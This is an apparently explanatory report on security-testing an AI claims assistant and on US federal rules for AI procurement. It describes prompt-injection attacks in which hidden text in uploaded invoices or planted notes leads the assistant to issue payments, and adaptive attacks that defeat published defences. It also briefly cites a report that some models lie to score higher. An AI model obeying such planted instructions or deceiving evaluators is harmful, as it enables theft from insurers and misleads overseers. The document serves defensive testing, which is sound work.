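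OWASP is developing a scoring system for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The latest version appears to be 0.8, announced in March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS adjusts a CVSS 4.0 score using ten factors that can amplify an agent's risk, a threat multiplier, and an allowance for existing safeguards. The document includes a caveat about ordinal scales, which put things in order without fixing the distance between them. If a scorer rates one agent's independence 1 and another's 2, the second isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, so arithmetic on such ratings can look more precise than it is. A buyer could use AIVSS to rank one vendor's findings, but making approval depend on a particular score would be premature.

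Until there is an agreed scale, the severity of the consequence and the success rate should be in separate columns. The insurer can then calculate its own loss from the double payment. If 3% of 1,000 malicious uploads succeed, it loses 30 payments of $640, or $19,200. The same calculation doesn't work for the leak of a medical file, because the insurer can't treat a 3% success rate as 3% of a leak.

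### Is a jailbreak with no further consequence a vulnerability?

Suppose a claimant spends an evening persuading the assistant to write an obscene poem about flood insurance. Nobody else sees the poem, no file leaks and no money is transferred.

The case against calling this a vulnerability is that the claimant gained nothing he wasn't entitled to, since he could have written the poem himself. The same argument applies to more serious content if it is easy to find elsewhere, and OWASP tells testers to consider whether it is. A practical objection is that if every wording that gets past a refusal counts as a vulnerability, the vendor's list will never end, and the case-number flaw may be overlooked.

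On the other hand, a safeguard has failed, and security teams don't usually excuse that because there is currently nothing valuable behind it. The vendor might connect a new tool next month, and the technique that produced the poem might then be used to make a payment. Some text is also dangerous by itself. Microsoft's scope for investigation includes content on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm that isn't readily available to the public.

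Part of the dispute comes from using "success" to mean both compliance with a request and a harmful consequence. Wan and colleagues separate the two, and they required different evidence for different requests. They counted a reply about weapons or hacking if it set out steps, even steps that wouldn't work, but they counted fake news only if it could cause harm, so an absurd story about pirates presumably wouldn't count.

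The better test is whether anyone relies on the refusal. If the insurer depends on the model's refusal to keep the assistant from promising excluded cover, a jailbreak that defeats it is a vulnerability in the product, even before a claimant tries to enforce the promise. If the refusal only spares the insurer embarrassment, the poem is a content issue and needs no severity score. The tester should record it either way, listing the consequence as "none demonstrated", because an automated tool also scored the copied sentence in the case summary as harmless, and that sentence turned out to be the first half of a theft.

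### What "fixed" can mean

The vendor could mark the planted-note finding "fixed" after several quite different repairs.

It could remove the assistant's permission to reissue payments, or make the code check the payment system for a failed-payment record first. Either change stops a planted note from triggering a second payment, whatever the note says and however often the repairer tries. Since the block is in ordinary code, one refused request at the payment tool is good evidence that it works. The tester still has to look for other ways to trigger a payment, because the fix blocks only this one.

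It could stop feeding old summaries back to the model. That would close one route for planted text but leave others open, such as the name field in a case record.

A filter on incoming invoices only lowers the rate of successful attacks. It may catch all 20 of the tester's wordings and miss a 21st, so the retest needs adaptive attacks, which the tester designs or revises to get past that filter. OWASP says plainly that surviving automatic rewordings proves little about a filter. Tools for producing them are widely available, so the result mainly rules out casual attackers.

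Retraining by the model provider also lowers the rate without closing the path, and it may change how the model behaves on everything else. A lower rate for the planted note does not show whether the new model is more willing to promise excluded cover, so the vendor should repeat the whole set of attacks and start a new record under the new version number.

An alarm is an even weaker fix, because the attack still works. But OWASP accepts that responding quickly enough to a detected attack may make the risk tolerable. The insurer might reasonably accept the risk if a claims handler can cancel the second payment before the bank sends it.

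The size of the retest matters for any repair that only lowers the success rate. At the original 3% rate, a useless filter would pass a retest of 20 independent runs 54% of the time. The tester needs 99 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%, and more if she reuses a few wordings. After 300 clean and varied runs, she can write "no successes in 300 attempts, upper limit about 1%", with the model version and the date, but she shouldn't mark the finding "closed".

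## What a clean report shows

Suppose the vendor repairs the claims assistant, the testers repeat the whole engagement, and this time they find nothing serious. The insurer would like to conclude that the product is safe to use. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The testers tried the right attacks.
2. They were as able as the people who will attack the product.
3. They tested the version that the insurer will use.
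4. Neither the product nor the attacks on it will change much afterwards.

A clean penetration test of ordinary software depends on the same premises, but they are harder to defend when the product contains a language model.

### Known attacks and new ones

The clearest evidence about the choice of attacks comes from CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and had a different name at the time. Its staff tested agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hidden instructions. They used AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings, including a bank. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and encounters data containing instructions to do something harmful.

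The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks to develop them and others they had held back to test them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the product. A vendor that ran only the existing attacks could truthfully have reported that its agent resisted almost nine in ten attempts.

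CAISI looked at five harmful tasks separately. A single attempt at each succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 25 attempts raised the average to 80%. Success rates varied widely between tasks. Stealing and deleting a user's files was among the harder tasks, but it would do far more damage than sending a harmless email to a stranger. The study covered one model from 2024, so its exact figures won't apply to other products.

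Defences also stop fewer new attacks than known ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters tested more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

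*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a more recent test, commissioned by Anthropic, of a setting in Claude Code, its commercial programming agent. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time, though on a small sample. The 720 clean runs are good evidence about those 72 scenarios, but not about scenarios the firm didn't think of.

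The insurer should ask how much time the testers spent on attacks designed for the claims assistant. A clean report based entirely on published attacks mainly shows that the assistant resists people who copy those attacks.

### How able the testers are

The insurer's test involved two people for three weeks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a much larger effort, a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, for prizes worth $171,800. They broke every model repeatedly and succeeded more than 62,000 times in all.

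Attacks through documents and other outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A payment to the repairer is a forbidden action that starts with a document, so a team that only typed into the claimant's chat box would have tested the route that succeeded less often. Gray Swan later replayed a selection of the best attacks, which produced nearly every kind of violation on most models within ten tries at each.

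Human testers can find attacks that automated tools miss. On a subset of their tests, Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with the combined efforts of people in an online contest. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people succeeded every time, even with only limited information about the target. A vendor that replaces its testers with a tool may therefore get a cleaner report without making its product safer.

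Contests may overstate how often real attackers would succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a dishonest repairer would have to guess at both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But they didn't study attacks that develop over several turns, and contestants usually had to hide the attack from the user as well as carry it out, which made success harder.

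Successes in the contest also rose roughly in line with attempts until the end, so the attackers did not appear to be running out of ideas. At Opus 4.5's rate of one success in 200 attempts, a team that made 200 typical attempts would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding nothing.

A repairer seeking $1,900 is unlikely to match hundreds of contestants, but he may not need to, because he can copy their attacks. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, while the reverse was not true. The premise about ability is probably defensible for the insurer if its testers start with the latest attacks of this kind. It is weaker for the federal agency,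 which uses the same product to pay disaster relief and would attract better-organised thieves.

### The version under test

Vendors often support their own reports with the model provider's published results. Those results apply to a particular configuration, and a different one can produce very different results.

VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat also reported Anthropic's figures for a later model, Opus 4.8, which put the success rate against the browser agent at 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

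A vendor that builds on the same model may use different settings and may not get the same safeguards. An invoice reader also does a different job from a browser agent. For any quoted figure, and for the vendor's own test, the insurer should ask which configuration was tested and whether the claims assistant matches it.

### Where resistance stands in late 2026

The best models have become much harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives late-2025 figures showing that attackers had a 33.6% chance of success against that model within ten attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July 2026 figure for Opus 5, which is 2.0% within 15 attempts. Both figures come from Gray Swan benchmarks, though the attacks may have changed in between. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System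 Card* (2026) reports that the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

Gray Swan's public tracker provides independent figures, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the tracker. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports the result for Moonshot's Kimi.

| Model | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts | Who published the figure |
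|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic, its developer |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI, its developer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic, a competitor |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI, its developer |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | Anthropic, a competitor |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show why this table is not a reliable ranking. Two developers tested the model with Gray Swan's attacks and got different results, presumably because the attack sets or settings differed. A gap of a few percentage points between models therefore means little when the figures come from different sources, but the gap between 2% and 94% is large enough to affect which model a vendor should build on.

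Gray Swan is more independent than a developer testing its own model. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* explains that Gray Swan keeps test items private so that they stay out of training data. But developers sponsor its contests, and Gray Swan gives each sponsoring developer the attacks that worked on that developer's models. This helps developers repair their models, but it could also make the models look better on similar attacks than on entirely new ones.

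The public institutes contribute mainly by helping to run and analyse the contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. In its published analysis of the contest with 13 models, all older than those in the table, CAISI noted that contestants successfully attacked each model at least once. The incentives for attackers have also grown. That contest offered $40,000 in prizes, while *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 for the one that opened in October 2026.

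*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) is closer to the insurer's situation because it tested models with instructions hidden in documents. On average, 10.7% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, and more than 80% succeeded against three small open-weight models. Sonnet 5 resisted at least 95% of the attacks in four categories, including attempts to override its instructions and to extract data. A test that covered only those four categories would have made the model look almost immune, but the attack success rate in the remaining categories must have been higher than the average.

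Some of the developers' figures are lower still. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against Astra in about 0.2% of indirect attempts. But none of these figures measures the chance that a thief will rob the insurer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes the same point about OpenAI's earlier results, which measure attempts in the company's own test environments. Schneier thinks nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

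### The defenders' reply

People who build and test these products can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that no security test proves the absence of flaws. Nasr and colleagues accept this, writing that even after trying as hard as possible, evaluators can at most report that they failed to break a defence. Tests still find real flaws, and the faulty bank-details page in the claims assistant was worth repairing whether or not the testers missed others. Developers now automate some of this searching. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, describes a model trained to attack other models so that the company can repair weaknesses before release.

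Testing also stops old flaws from coming back. A regression suite is a stored set of past attacks and ordinary tasks that engineers rerun after each change. OpenAI uses one to check that Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. A suite becomes less useful as models get better at passing it, and OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models score too well on them. The vendor therefore needs to keep adding new attacks and shouldn't present a perfect score on old attacks as evidence that the product resists new ones.

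Limits on permissions are a better answer because they work even when an attacker fools the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a Microsoft technique called FIDES, which uses information-flow control. Such software generally tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that untrusted data has influenced. The claims assistant's rule about accounts already on file is a much simpler limit with the same advantage.

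A limit that the model must apply is less reliable than one enforced by code. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. In tests with ambiguous tasks, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. These tests measured agents' mistakes, not their resistance to hidden text. They still show that a written policy can greatly reduce failures but leave a few in every hundred runs. Code that blocks any payment without a recorded approval would leave none, unless the code had a flaw.

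Permission limits also let the insurer rely on a clean report without proof that nobody can fool the model, which no test can provide. The report needs to show that a fooled model can't pay a stranger, and testers can check this with forged payment requests. The model version and the testers' skill at writing hidden instructions then matter less. The four premises remain fully important only for harms that no permission covers, such as a misleading summary or a promise of excluded cover.

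### Stating what was not tested

A clean result applies only to what the testers tried, so the report should include a coverage statement that lists what they tested and what they left out. OpenAI set a good example of the tone when it reported that Astra did not try to attack two decoy services the company had planted in a set of very hard hacking problems. OpenAI warned that the result is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test involved only those two services in unusual conditions.

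A coverage statement for the claims assistant might read:

> From 2 to 20 March, we tested uploaded invoices and photographs, the claimant's chat, and the payment and letter tools, in English, with the live product's filters switched on. The work included 4,000 automated runs of published attacks and eight days of manual testing, three of them on attacks designed against the invoice filter. We did not test claims that arrive by email, because the feature was unfinished; documents in Spanish, for lack of time; changes to the shared policy pages; the insurer's real payment system; or a type of jailbreak that the model provider refused to permit.

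The insurer can act on each omission. It can keep email claims switched off until someone tests them, and it can pay for two more days of testing with a Spanish speaker. The reasons for the omissions are useful too, because a shortage of time is easier to fix than a provider's refusal. No statement can list attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the report should mention the three days of new attacks separately.

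### What should trigger a retest

Even if the vendor keeps its own code unchanged, it may not control the model, whose behaviour can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI notes in its system card that comparison figures for its earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures at launch.

Four kinds of change should lead to a retest, even if the vendor thinks of the change as minor.

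| Change | What it can undo | Least that the vendor should test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or variant | Resistance to attacks, and the wording and format of replies | The whole regression suite, plus some new manual attacks |
| System prompt | An older instruction that the new text weakens or contradicts | Refusals, promises of cover, human review and ordinary claims |
| Tools or their permissions | The assumption that a manipulated reply has no consequence | Forged requests to the tool, and every stored attack that ever altered the model's output |
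| Data source | Control over who can put text in front of the model | Hidden instructions through the new source, and searches under different users' logins |

Switching between variants of one model can change how often attacks succeed. In Anthropic's comparison, attackers succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.6 Luna as against GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a tool also calls for a retest, because a failure the testers recorded as harmless may now cost money.

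The vendor should also retest on a fixed date, even when nothing has changed, because attackers keep learning. The insurer needs a way to learn about changes it can't see, for example through change notices like those the US General Services Administration asks of its contractors.

### A silent model update

Suppose the testers finish on 20 March. The vendor's code requests the model by a general name, and on 14 April the provider connects that name to a newer version. Nobody at the vendor changes anything. But the vendor logs the version identifier that comes back with each reply, and a new identifier automatically starts the regression suite. By the next morning it has these results, each from 200 runs:

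| Stored test | Failures, 20 March | Failures, 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text sends a payment to a new account | 0 | 0 |
| A planted note triggers a second payment | 0 | 0 |
| A planted note reaches the case summary | 4 | 58 |
| A reduced payment goes out without human review | 0 | 131 |
| The assistant promises excluded cover | 6 | 1 |

The two payment attacks still fail because ordinary code stops them. The new model is better at reading policies, so it makes fewer false promises. But it copies more of each invoice into the summary, including the hidden sentences.

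The reviews are missing because the code doesn't recognize one of the new model's labels. Under the system prompt, the model must label each decision "full", "reduced" or "refused". The code sends "reduced" and "refused" decisions to a person and treats any other label as "full". The old model always used the three specified labels, but the new one writes "partial" about two-thirds of the time, so the code pays the reduced amount and nobody reviews the decision. This could happen even if the provider had truthfully announced the new version as more resistant to prompt injection.

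The vendor goes back to the old version, which the provider still offers under its full identifier. It changes the code to send any unfamiliar label to a person, then reruns the suite on both versions. It also works on the summaries before it tries the new model again. If the vendor had run the suite only before its own releases, the fault would have lasted 35 working days, until the next release seven weeks later. At 12 reduced claims a day, about 275 claimants would have had their payments cut without the review that the provider's terms require.

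The flaw was already in the code in March. The testers could have found it then by sending the code a forged reply with an unrecognized label.

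## What US civilian agencies require

The insurer can decide for itself whether to pay for a test like that, but the federal agency that pays disaster-relief claims has to follow rules, which vary widely in force. Memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) bind agencies but not their suppliers. A contract clause binds the supplier only once a contracting officer, the official who can commit the government, has put it in the contract. FedRAMP's rules bind cloud companies that want to keep its approval. NIST's guidance is voluntary for suppliers until a contract or a binding policy adopts it, and drafts are not binding.

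### What OMB tells agencies to test

In April 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-25-21 on how agencies use AI. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, access to government services. An assistant that decides whether a flood victim gets $640 probably qualifies. If it does, the agency must test it before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it in use, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal.

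The tests must reflect the outcomes the agency expects in real use. Agencies often can't see a vendor's code, model or data. OMB still requires them to test, using another method such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results.

OMB doesn't mention penetration testing or red teaming in this duty. The agency could run 1,000 honest invoices through the claims assistant, compare the decisions with those of its own staff, and reasonably say it had complied without testing any invoices that contained hidden text. An official who wanted an adversarial test could sensibly argue that fraud is an expected outcome for any product that pays out money, but a vendor could dispute that reading. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing, and limited pilots can be exempt from the duty.

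M-25-22, issued at the same time, covers buying AI. It directs agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor, to prevent their non-public data from being used to train commercial models without consent, and to include the high-impact practices in their contracts. It leaves the choice of security tests to the agency. It helps testers mainly through its effect on contract terms, because an agency can test only what its contract lets it access.

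M-26-04, from December 2025, mentions red teaming in connection with bias in a model's outputs. It implements an executive order under which agencies may buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies may ask vendors about their red teaming to help check this. A vendor could answer in full with a report from a team that asked the assistant several hundred politically loaded questions but never tested it with an uploaded invoice. An agency that wants to know about stolen payments needs to ask separately and shouldn't cite M-26-04 as its authority. The defence department has its own version of this memorandum.

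### GSA's clause: three versions in seven months

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for itself and runs the Federal Supply Schedule, a set of standing contracts that other agencies can order from. In 2026, GSA wrote a contract clause for AI, numbered 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation (GSAR).

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contracting officers to insert its clause in every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) reports that GSA issued the draft on March 6 and asked for comments within two weeks. The draft banned AI components from non-US entities and prohibited systems from refusing requests based on their makers' discretionary policies. Testers normally count a refusal as a safeguard that worked, but under this draft some refusals might have been a breach of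 contract.

GSA withdrew both provisions in June, when it published a second draft for comment before deciding how to proceed, as explained in its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The new draft covered only language models that process government data, and it divided the supply chain into developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers. According to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), a contractor would have needed an attestation from each of them.

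The software trade group BSA objected that companies that only supply a language model as a service would probably be unable to comply, and it wanted the clause limited to the models' developers. That objection is partly right, since the claims assistant's vendor can't attest to much about a model it reaches only through prompts. BSA also asked GSA to exclude retrieval mechanisms and knowledge bases from the clause, which would have left out one of the assistant's weakest layers.

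GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19.

| | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | A language model processes government data, with exceptions | Language-model functionality is a material feature, and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it |
| Suppliers | The contractor answers for its AI service providers | Separate duties for four roles, with attestations | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
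| Accuracy and bias | "Unbiased AI Principles" | More detailed duties under the same principles | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspending use | If the system doesn't comply | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | At any time |

### Which contracts the clause reaches

The claims assistant meets both parts of the final test, because the language model is central to the product and the agency's claim files go into it. The clause would not apply if the vendor used a language model only in its back office. It also excludes commercial products in which the model is incidental, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). In either case, the clause automatically drops out of the contract unless the contracting officer specifies otherwise.

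The clause's reach also depends on who does the buying. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a standing departure from its own regulation. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that this makes it policy until GSA withdraws it or puts it through formal rulemaking. In *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, GSA's senior procurement executive, Koses (2026), applied the January edition of these deviations to all GSA contracting activities and procurements. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes the same scope for the new clause.

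So if the disaster-relief agency signs its own contract with the vendor, the clause doesn't apply automatically. If it orders through the Federal Supply Schedule, the clause applies once GSA adds it to the Schedule contracts. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) says GSA plans to do this through a change called Refresh 34. Contracting officers can also add the clause to an existing contract, but under the rules Koses set out, they must give the contractor something of value in return ("appropriate consideration").

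### Subcontractors and existing evidence

A contractor must pass the clause's requirements down to any subcontractor that handles government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the AI. GSA took these categories from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The claims assistant's model provider receives the text of claimants' medical reports with every request, so the rule presumably covers it. The rule would not cover a company that only published an open model's weights and never saw any claims. Nvidia had argued for this approach over the summer, and FedScoop quotes one of its executives as saying "obligations should follow the data".

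The contractor must also use best efforts to vet these subcontractors. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports that it can do so with attestations and existing documents, such as FedRAMP, audit or certification material. This spares a model provider from answering the same questions for every customer. But the contractor could then meet its duty with certificates that don't show whether anyone has tested for prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in an invoice.

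MeriTalk reports that government data must generally stay on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorised services unless the contracting officer consents otherwise in writing. A vendor that calls its model through an ordinary commercial account may therefore have to switch services. It should then repeat its tests on the new service, because prompts would pass through different servers and perhaps different filters.

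### Changes, incidents and deadlines

The clause sets several deadlines, and a vendor that depends on someone else's model could miss some of them through no fault of its own.

| Event | Deadline for telling the government |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing a language model | 30 calendar days beforehand |
| The provider announces that it will retire a model | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
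| A material change materially weakens guardrails, worsens performance or truthfulness, or increases bias | Within 7 calendar days |
| Material breach of the clause | 72 hours after actual knowledge |
| Incident that may affect government data in the language model | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates until resolution |

Suppose the provider writes to the vendor on Friday, October 30, to say that it will retire the assistant's model on December 15. The vendor must tell the agency by November 6. Replacing the model is a material change that requires 30 days' notice, so the vendor must also notify the agency of the replacement by November 15. If the provider had given only three weeks' notice, the vendor could not have met the 30-day requirement, although Legal 500 mentions separate rules for emergency changes.

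The silent update in April would have been harder to handle, because the vendor learned of it only afterwards and could not have given advance notice. If the contract had contained this clause, the vendor would have needed to request the model by its full version identifier or get the provider to promise early warning. Thirty days is also long enough for the agency to run its own stored attacks, if it has any, against a new model.

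Test findings can also include incidents that must be reported. When the tester tricked the assistant into paying an invented claimant twice, she was working on a copy with no government data in it, so the finding looks like a weakness to repair, not a reportable incident. If she had been testing the live product and a real claimant's medical report had appeared on her screen, the vendor would probably have had 72 hours to report it. The contractor must also preserve evidence for 90 days, which conflicts with the usual instruction to testers to delete real data immediately. The rules of engagement should specify who reports an incident and who keeps the evidence.

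According to Mondaq, a vendor that operates a FedRAMP-authorised system can rely on the reports it already makes to FedRAMP or CISA instead of reporting separately, provided that they contain substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives them at the same time.

### The government's right to assess the model

GSA keeps the right to run "automated assessments" of the language model for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government", according to the text FedScoop quotes. The list doesn't name security, but the last item is broad enough to include prompt injection, and "safety" may cover some jailbreaks. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* adds that contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods on request, but these relate to the unbiased AI principles.

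The clause gives the government a right to test but leaves open whether the vendor must commission a penetration test or red team first. The accounts from FedScoop, MeriTalk, Mondaq and Legal 500 describe no such duty, but they are summaries, and the contract's own wording determines what the vendor must do. An agency that wants such a test should not assume that the clause already requires the vendor to provide one, and a vendor should read the full clause in its solicitation before telling anyone that it has no such duty.

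An automated assessment of the model would probably also miss a theft like the one with the planted note, because that theft depended partly on flaws in the ordinary code. The clause overrides the contractor's commercial agreements, according to Mondaq. The model provider could still suspend the account, however, so the vendor should get the provider's written permission before the agency begins testing.

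Another provision, which may help a security tester more, requires the system to give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", according to MeriTalk. If the product uses retrieval, reasoning or agentic steps, it must make available a summary of the recorded steps and an audit trail that the agency's software can read. A tester without the vendor's logs might learn from these which layer stopped an attack. The requirement covers only the steps that the system records, not the model's internal reasoning.

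Deletion is also easy to test. When the contract ends, the vendor must delete government data from its indexes, embeddings, caches and backups and document the deletion. The vendor's documentation can be wrong, so the agency could ask a tester to search for a few deleted files, as OWASP recommends.

### FedRAMP: the established duty to attack the product

FedRAMP has the most established practice of requiring test attacks on a supplier's system. NIST's standard set of controls requires penetration testing only for the most sensitive systems. FedRAMP's older "Rev5" requirements, named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue, extend this requirement to moderate-risk systems and add a cyber red team exercise, which is different from AI red teaming.

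FedRAMP's 2022 penetration test guidance sets out six attack vectors, each defined by where the attacker starts and what he is trying to reach.

| Attack vector | What it would mean for the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| External to corporate | A phishing email to the vendor's administrators |
| External to target system | An attack from the internet on the login and upload pages |
| Tenant to management system | A customer's user tries to reach the vendor's administrative tools |
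| Tenant to tenant | A user at the insurer tries to read the agency's claim files |
| Mobile application to target system | An attack through the claimants' telephone app, if there is one |
| Client-side application or agents to target system | An attack through software that the vendor installs on customers' computers |

"Agents" in the last row are small helper programs on a user's machine, not AI agents. A vendor might misread the row and think FedRAMP has covered its AI assistant's decisions since 2022.

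The six vectors don't exclude prompt injection, but they don't require anyone to test for it. The shared search index with a missing permission check fits "tenant to tenant" well, and a good assessor would look for it. The repairer's invoice fits badly because the repairer starts outside the system and never breaks in. Instead, a legitimate user brings his attack in through the upload page. An assessor could therefore test all six vectors conscientiously without trying the invoice attack.

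### The 2026 rules

FedRAMP replaced much of this documentation in June 2026 with its Consolidated Rules for 2026. The new rules call an authorisation a "certification" and state duties using "must" and "should", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) says the rules become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, and that the programme will stop taking applications for new Rev5 certifications after June 11, 2027. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* warns that providers that don't adjust will lose their certification. Until January 2027, a buyer may see reports written under either set of rules and should ask which one applies.

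The rules also vary by class of certification. For example, FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) requires that FedRAMP be able to reach a provider's security staff, and includes tests of how quickly they respond. A vendor that mentions "FedRAMP response testing" may be describing this check on how it handles messages from FedRAMP.

Elevate's *FedRAMP Penetration Testing* describes penetration testing as one required technique within a continuous duty to find vulnerabilities, rather than a separate annual exercise. This would fit the direction of FedRAMP's 2025 standard on detecting vulnerabilities, which expected providers to look for them continuously by several methods, including assessment, scanning and bug bounties. But Elevate is a consultancy that sells these tests, so it has an interest in how customers read the rules. The agency should check FedRAMP's text for the duty, the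 frequency and the tester independence required for the vendor's class before it relies on an annual report.

### An AI component inside the boundary

FedRAMP has generally decided whether to assess a component based on what it does with federal data. Its 2025 standard on assessment scope included everything, whether or not it was AI, that was likely to handle federal customers' data or affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also included how a provider configures and uses other companies' services to handle that data.

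The claims assistant's model clearly qualifies, since it reads medical reports and its output can alter a payment record. If the vendor ran an open-weight model on its own servers, the assessor could examine those servers like any others. If an outside provider hosts the model, the assessor can examine how the vendor connects to it, what data the vendor sends and what the vendor's code does with the reply. For the provider's own systems, the vendor would normally cite the provider's FedRAMP approval or, if there is none, explain the risk and what the vendor has done to limit it.

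This treatment covers the ordinary security of the model quite well. An assessor can check whether the connection is encrypted and whether the provider separates its customers' data. If hidden text in the invoice produces a false payment record, that arguably compromises the integrity of federal data, so the assessor has good reason to test the invoice. But a FedRAMP approval for the provider's cloud can't show how the model behaves with the vendor's system prompt and payment tool.

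### NIST's overlays and profile

NIST has been writing documents that might eventually fill this gap. In August 2025, it proposed five control overlays for AI systems, each of which selects and adjusts controls from the general security catalogue, SP 800-53, for a particular kind of system. The five cover generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The claims assistant would need at least the first and third, and its fraud classifier would need the second. In January 2026, NIST released an outline for the predictive AI overlay, which would help with the classifier but not with the invoice.

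The Cyber AI Profile helps organisations set priorities. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 that applies its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Like AI 100-2, the profile has no pass mark.

Neither a proposal for overlays nor a preliminary profile gives an agency authority to demand a red-team report. An agency could still write either one into a contract, and an overlay would gain real force if an agency adopted it when approving a system. A vendor whose tender mentions "NIST's AI overlays" should ask which overlay and version apply, and whether the agency expects an independent test of the controls or only a description of them.

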